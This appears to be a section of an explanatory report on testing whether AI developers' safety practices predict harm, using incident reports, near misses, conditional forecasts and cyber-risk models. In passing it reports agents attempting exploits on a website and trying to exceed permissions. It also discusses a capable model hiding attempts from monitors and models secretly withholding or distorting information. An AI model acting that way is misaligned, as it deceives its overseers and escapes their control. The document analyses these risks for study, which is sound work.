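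Aviation has the best-known system for collecting incident reports. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe errors and close calls, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA is well suited to run the system because it has no power to punish anyone. McGregor wants the same blameless culture for AI, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn.

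A rise in incident reports may mean that reporting has improved, not that incidents have become more common. For example, suppose a developer has 200 near misses in a year and staff report a fifth of them, or 40. The developer then promises not to blame anyone and fixes several weaknesses. The next year it has only 150 near misses, but staff report 60 per cent of them, or 90. Near misses have fallen by a quarter, while reports have more than doubled. NASA warns users of its own data that voluntary reports can't show how common an event is.

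An incident reporting system like aviation's would therefore help people learn about AI hazards, but it would be a poor way to test whether safety indicators predict outcomes, especially if regulators penalise companies for reporting many incidents.

Airlines have a second source of data that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Onboard recorders store each flight's speed and height, and analysts can count how many landings began too fast. AI developers could similarly check a random sample of agent sessions each month for attempts to exceed the agent's permissions. Every company would have to use the same definition of an attempt and a comparable monitor, and outsiders would have to check the sampling. This would provide both the number of near misses and the number of sessions, which would solve the denominator problem for this one kind of failure. The count would leave out any attempts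 the monitor failed to detect, and a company whose customers gave agents more ambitious tasks would still face more risk per session.

Outside reports often lack the details needed to compare an incident with a developer's safety practices. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents run by a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, had attempted exploits on its website. Epoch didn't name the models or their developers because it had not verified which ones were involved. This was responsible, but it means that nobody can compare the event with any developer's practices.

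A near miss is also only a surrogate for serious harm. Airlines can check near misses against actual crashes, at least across many years and countries. AI has had hardly any serious accidents to allow such a check, and Hallowell's result on injuries and deaths shows that a frequent event need not track a rare one. Near misses are most likely to be informative when they share a cause with the feared outcome and differ only in whether the last safeguard held. A filter blocking an agent's attempt to reach the internet fits that description much better than a chatbot giving a rude answer.

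### Harm that can't supply data

Researchers can't use incident records to test whether safety practices reduce the risk of human extinction. Any data they could collect would contain zero extinctions at every company, whatever its practices, and a correlation is undefined when one of the measures doesn't vary. Waiting for more data won't help, because nobody would be left to analyze it after an extinction. A record without extinctions is also weak evidence that the risk was small, because survivors would find the same record if the risk had been large.

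Catastrophes that people survive could supply a little data, but the harm would be unacceptable. If a terrorist group used a model to start a pandemic, researchers would have one event, probably linked to one or two developers. Governments would then change the rules so much that any earlier relationship between practices and outcomes might no longer hold.

Researchers can test indicators only on smaller harms and must assume that the results extend to larger ones. That assumption is more reasonable for some practices than for others. Cutting off internet access during tests should hinder careless and dangerous agents similarly. Results for monitoring may not extend as well, because a record of blocked attempts includes only those the monitor caught. A model capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to hide its attempts, which would then not be counted as near misses.

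## Forecasts and risk models that link indicators to harm

Incident records can't show how safety practices affect the risk of a catastrophe, so researchers have asked people to estimate such links. Some researchers ask forecasters how much a near-term event would change their estimate of a distant harm. Others divide a harm into steps and ask experts how AI affects each one. Both methods produce numerical estimates that people can debate, but nobody has been able to check them against real catastrophes.

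### Conditional forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how to make forecasts more useful to decision makers. Its researchers McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for events that would tell people the most about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. The study went roughly like this:

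1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term predictions. Each person named events that would change their estimate and said by how much.
2. The team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with detailed rules for deciding the answer.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which helped the team choose the ones to study further.
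4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the chosen questions. They estimated the probability of the event, and the probability of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts answered a few questions each. In the end, 13 of the 75 questions received these fuller ratings.

The probability of extinction without the event follows from the other answers. One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent. One of the questions was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030. This person gave that event a probability of only 0.5 per cent but would raise the risk of extinction to 10 per cent if it happened. For the figures to be consistent, the risk without the event must be about 0.05 per cent:

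0.005 × 10% + 0.995 × 0.05% ≈ 0.1%

### The value of a question

A question is valuable if its answer is likely to make a forecaster much more certain about the outcome. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest at a probability of 50 per cent and zero when someone is sure:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Let p be the present probability of the harm and q the probability of the event. Let p₁ be the probability of the harm if the event happens, and p₀ the probability if it doesn't. The value of the question is the expected fall in uncertainty:

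value = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀)

McCaslin and colleagues divide this by H(p) to get the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. For the superforecaster above, uncertainty falls from 0.0114 to an expected 0.0085, a reduction of about 25 per cent. An event that would completely change a forecaster's mind can still have little value if it is almost certain not to happen.

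### The most informative questions about AI

The two groups started very far apart. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, and the experts at 16.8 per cent. This table shows how much of their uncertainty some of the highest-rated questions would remove on average:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
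| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, elections or housing | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts find AI hard to make safe, spending is high and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned (truly pursuing the goals people intend) | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

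The superforecasters learned most from events in which AI does visible harm, while the experts learned more from whether researchers had managed to align AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, from a separate project by the Institute, reports a similar finding. Sceptics were mostly unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their views.

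Questions from the interviews that were due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The websites are a weak benchmark, because their users choose questions that interest them and aren't looking for signs of extinction.

The rankings are also fragile. The 3.6 per cent in the second row comes mostly from the one superforecaster whose answers appear above. No difference between questions within either group was statistically significant. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings was 0.03. In the quick round, every superforecaster thought they would learn nothing from growth in AI revenue, but it ranked second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey.

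Very few of the questions concern developers' practices. McCaslin and colleagues placed 25 of the 75 under alignment, and only four of those deal with how developers regard safety work. Only one of the 75 counts something developers do for safety. It is partly about whether any of the three leading companies has less than 5 per cent of its research staff working on the most serious risks, and it was not among the 13 questions that received full ratings. None of the 75 covers safety frameworks, outside testing before release or protection for whistleblowers.

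The experts may still have considered these practices informative. The project ended in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published the first safety framework, so most such practices were new or did not exist yet. The interviewers also asked mainly for signs of growing danger, and people are more likely to respond by naming a disaster than a company policy.

### Updating on a safety practice

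The same method works for a practice. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company will cause some serious harm. The forecaster also thinks that a certain practice would be present in 60 per cent of the cases in which the harm occurs and 80 per cent of those in which it doesn't. Out of 1,000 such cases, we would expect:

| | Harm | No harm | Total | Probability of harm |
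|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice present | 60 | 720 | 780 | 7.7% |
| Practice absent | 40 | 180 | 220 | 18.2% |
| All cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

The forecaster's estimate falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent if the practice is present and rises to 18.2 per cent if it is absent. Finding that a common practice is absent therefore changes the estimate more than finding that it is present. By the formula above, checking for the practice removes about 2.8 per cent of the forecaster's uncertainty, which would put this check among the better questions in the superforecasters' list.

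If nearly every company adopted the practice, perhaps because a law required it, it might be present in 97 per cent of harmful cases and 99 per cent of harmless ones. Finding it would then lower the estimated chance of harm only from 10 to 9.8 per cent. Its absence would raise the estimate to 25 per cent, but only 12 cases in 1,000 would lack it. Checking for the practice would remove about 0.35 per cent of the uncertainty, an eighth of the earlier figure, though the practice may still prevent just as much harm as before.

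The answer depends heavily on the forecaster's guesses. If the practice were present in 75 per cent of harmful cases instead of 60, seeing it would lower the estimate only to 9.4 per cent. The surrogate index estimates these weights from past data, but a forecaster of AI catastrophes has to choose them by judgement.

Forecasters can also double-count practices that usually occur together. If a company has two practices and the forecaster treats each as separate evidence of the same strength, the estimate falls to 5.9 per cent. But if every company with one practice also has the other, the second adds no information and the estimate should stay at 7.7 per cent. A forecaster who treats every indicator on a 37-indicator scorecard as separate evidence could become very confident because of a single fact, such as that the company is large and well organised.

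As with workplace certification, part of the difference may exist because more careful companies are more likely to adopt the practice. A careless company forced to adopt it might therefore not reduce its risk to 7.7 per cent.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

Most safety frameworks tie safeguards to levels of capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that because these frameworks leave out the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough.

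*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that developers keep a register of risks with two kinds of measure for each. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skills. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works, such as how often a filter blocks requests for help with an attack. The register also names the person responsible for each risk and gives its level before and after the safeguards.

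Stelling and colleagues explain that a company should first decide what probability and severity of harm it will accept, then use the two indicators to apply that limit. For example, it might decide that once a model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, its filter must block 99 per cent of attack requests. The control indicator is stricter than a scorecard item on whether the company has a filter, because a filter that blocks half of the requests would fail.

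But the company also has to know that a score of 40 per cent, combined with a filter that blocks 99 per cent, keeps the risk below its limit. It can't know this without an estimate of how much harm a given score implies.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at SaferAI, tried to provide such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack. In each of their models, the expected damage per year depends on four factors:

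damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

One model covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. It concerns attackers in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. Here is how such a model gets from a score to an estimate, with invented numbers:

1. **Risk without AI.** Analysts use past attacks to estimate that 100 groups make 20 attempts each a year. An attack has five steps, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, so about 5 per cent of attacks succeed. Each success costs the victim $1 million, and the total is about $100 million a year.
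2. **The score.** Researchers test an AI system on Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of hacking tasks that serve as the key risk indicators.
3. **The link.** Experts estimate what would change if attackers had a system with that score, and give a range for each answer. They expect 120 groups, 25 attempts each and $1.1 million per success. They also think that AI would raise the chance of completing one of the five steps to 66 per cent, so that about 6 per cent of attacks succeed.
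4. **The new estimate.** Multiplying the four factors gives about $198 million a year.
5. **The range.** A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them and repeats this many times, which shows how uncertain the total is.

The damage almost doubled even though no factor rose by more than 25 per cent. Errors in the factors multiply in the same way. Suppose the experts are 90 per cent sure that each factor is between half and twice their estimate. If their errors are independent and roughly lognormal (as likely to be too low by a given multiple as too high by it), the 90 per cent range for the total damage runs from about $50 million to $790 million. If one mistake, such as overrating how much success on benchmark tasks helps in a real attack, affects all four factors, the range could be as wide as $12 million to $3.2 billion.

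The real estimates have similar problems. In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts gave figures for one of the nine risk models, discussed their disagreements and then answered again. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the link between benchmark results and harm is least certain for the most capable AI systems.

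Because consulting nine experts is expensive, Murray and colleagues also had language models simulate experts to produce estimates on a larger scale, and asked one human expert to look for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the models predicted a lower total risk and gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. The narrower ranges are not evidence that the models' estimates about ransomware gangs are better informed than the human ones.

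In seven of the nine models, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of the time than without AI, and much higher still with a system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can see which figures they disagree about, and that is a good reason to publish even poor estimates.

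Such a model can account for a developer's safeguards through their effect on the same four factors. If a filter removed half of the increase in each one, the damage in the example would be about $143 million instead of $198 million. The filter would then prevent $55 million in damage a year, but this estimate depends entirely on the assumption that it removes half of the increase. To support that assumption, the developer would need a control indicator and evidence that attackers blocked by the filter don't simply use another company's model. A record showing only that the company has a filter wouldn't provide either.

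### Checking the forecasters

When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20 per cent probability, about 20 per cent of them happen. Researchers can check calibration on questions that are soon settled, such as how many companies will publish a safety framework by the end of the year or what score the best model will get on a benchmark.

Forecasters have predicted AI benchmark results poorly. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to an earlier forecasting tournament found in September 2025 that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent chance to benchmark results that later occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute said in a 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

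These errors concern how soon AI will reach a level of ability, and a forecaster who makes them can still be right about how dangerous that level is. Suppose a forecaster gives a benchmark result a 10 per cent probability, and puts the risk of a catastrophe at 5 per cent if the result occurs and 1 per cent if it doesn't. The overall risk is then 1.4 per cent. If the result occurs, the forecaster should raise the estimate to 5 per cent, but the surprise is not evidence that the 5 per cent figure was wrong.

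If the forecaster stayed at 1.4 per cent, however, that would be evidence against the conditional forecast. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, to see whether they change their minds as they said they would. One question may already have an answer. It resolves "yes" if a leading developer reports that one of its most advanced models behaved deceptively, and OpenAI reported roughly that in 2025, when it described models that secretly withheld or distorted information. The superforecasters had said that a "yes" would multiply their estimates of extinction risk by 3.2 on average. If their estimates have barely changed, either they did not mean what they said or they had imagined something more alarming than a laboratory test.

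The 2026 break-ins raise a similar difficulty for the question about power-seeking. The question's rules cover hacking by an AI system that its developer then tries to disable, and it is debatable whether stopping a test counts as disabling the system. If it does, an event that experts considered a serious warning has already happened, though probably in a milder form than most of them had in mind.

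Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer a faster check on whether anyone can pick informative indicators. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to name, for each of 293 market questions, an event due within 30 days that would change the odds. They then compared the market price in the 24 hours before and after the event's outcome became known. They could not observe how the price would have moved if the event had gone the other way, so they could not calculate the value of a single question, only an average over many.

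The best of the eight models did only slightly better than a baseline that used random timing. The test used language models rather than human experts, but the conditions were favourable, with recent news, busy markets and answers within weeks. Choosing indicators for a catastrophe decades away is presumably much harder. The method also measures changes in traders' beliefs, and traders who correctly bet on human extinction could not be paid.

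### From short-range to long-range accuracy

McCaslin and colleagues note that most studies of forecasting accuracy cover periods of up to two years. They cite research by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some types of question, though they were much less accurate than two-year forecasts. That is some reason to prefer a good forecaster's long-range view to a bad one's. But those questions were about slow changes in world politics, which have many historical precedents.

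Forecasters are especially weak at estimating very small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included examples of unlikely events. A good record on forecasts between 10 and 90 per cent is weak evidence that someone can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

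Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public version of the extinction question and its four best indicators, stays open until July 2100. If humanity survives until then, the result will favour the superforecasters' average extinction forecast of 0.25 per cent over the experts' 16.8 per cent by a factor of only 1.2 (0.9975 divided by 0.832). Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then favour the superforecasters by about 55 to 45.

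*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring, which rewards top forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. Researchers can score these predictions immediately, and the incentive discourages careless guesses. But if all the forecasters share a mistake, they will all score well for predicting it.

Forecasts about smaller harms can still be scored within a reasonable time. A forecaster could state the probability that a company will have an agent break-in next year if it monitors all its hacking tests, and the probability if it doesn't. At the end of the year, the forecast whose condition was met would be scored. With nine companies, scores would accumulate slowly, and an unnoticed or undisclosed break-in would make the forecaster look wrong. But these forecasts would link a developer's practice to a real loss of control, which almost none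 of the 75 questions in the extinction study come close to doing.
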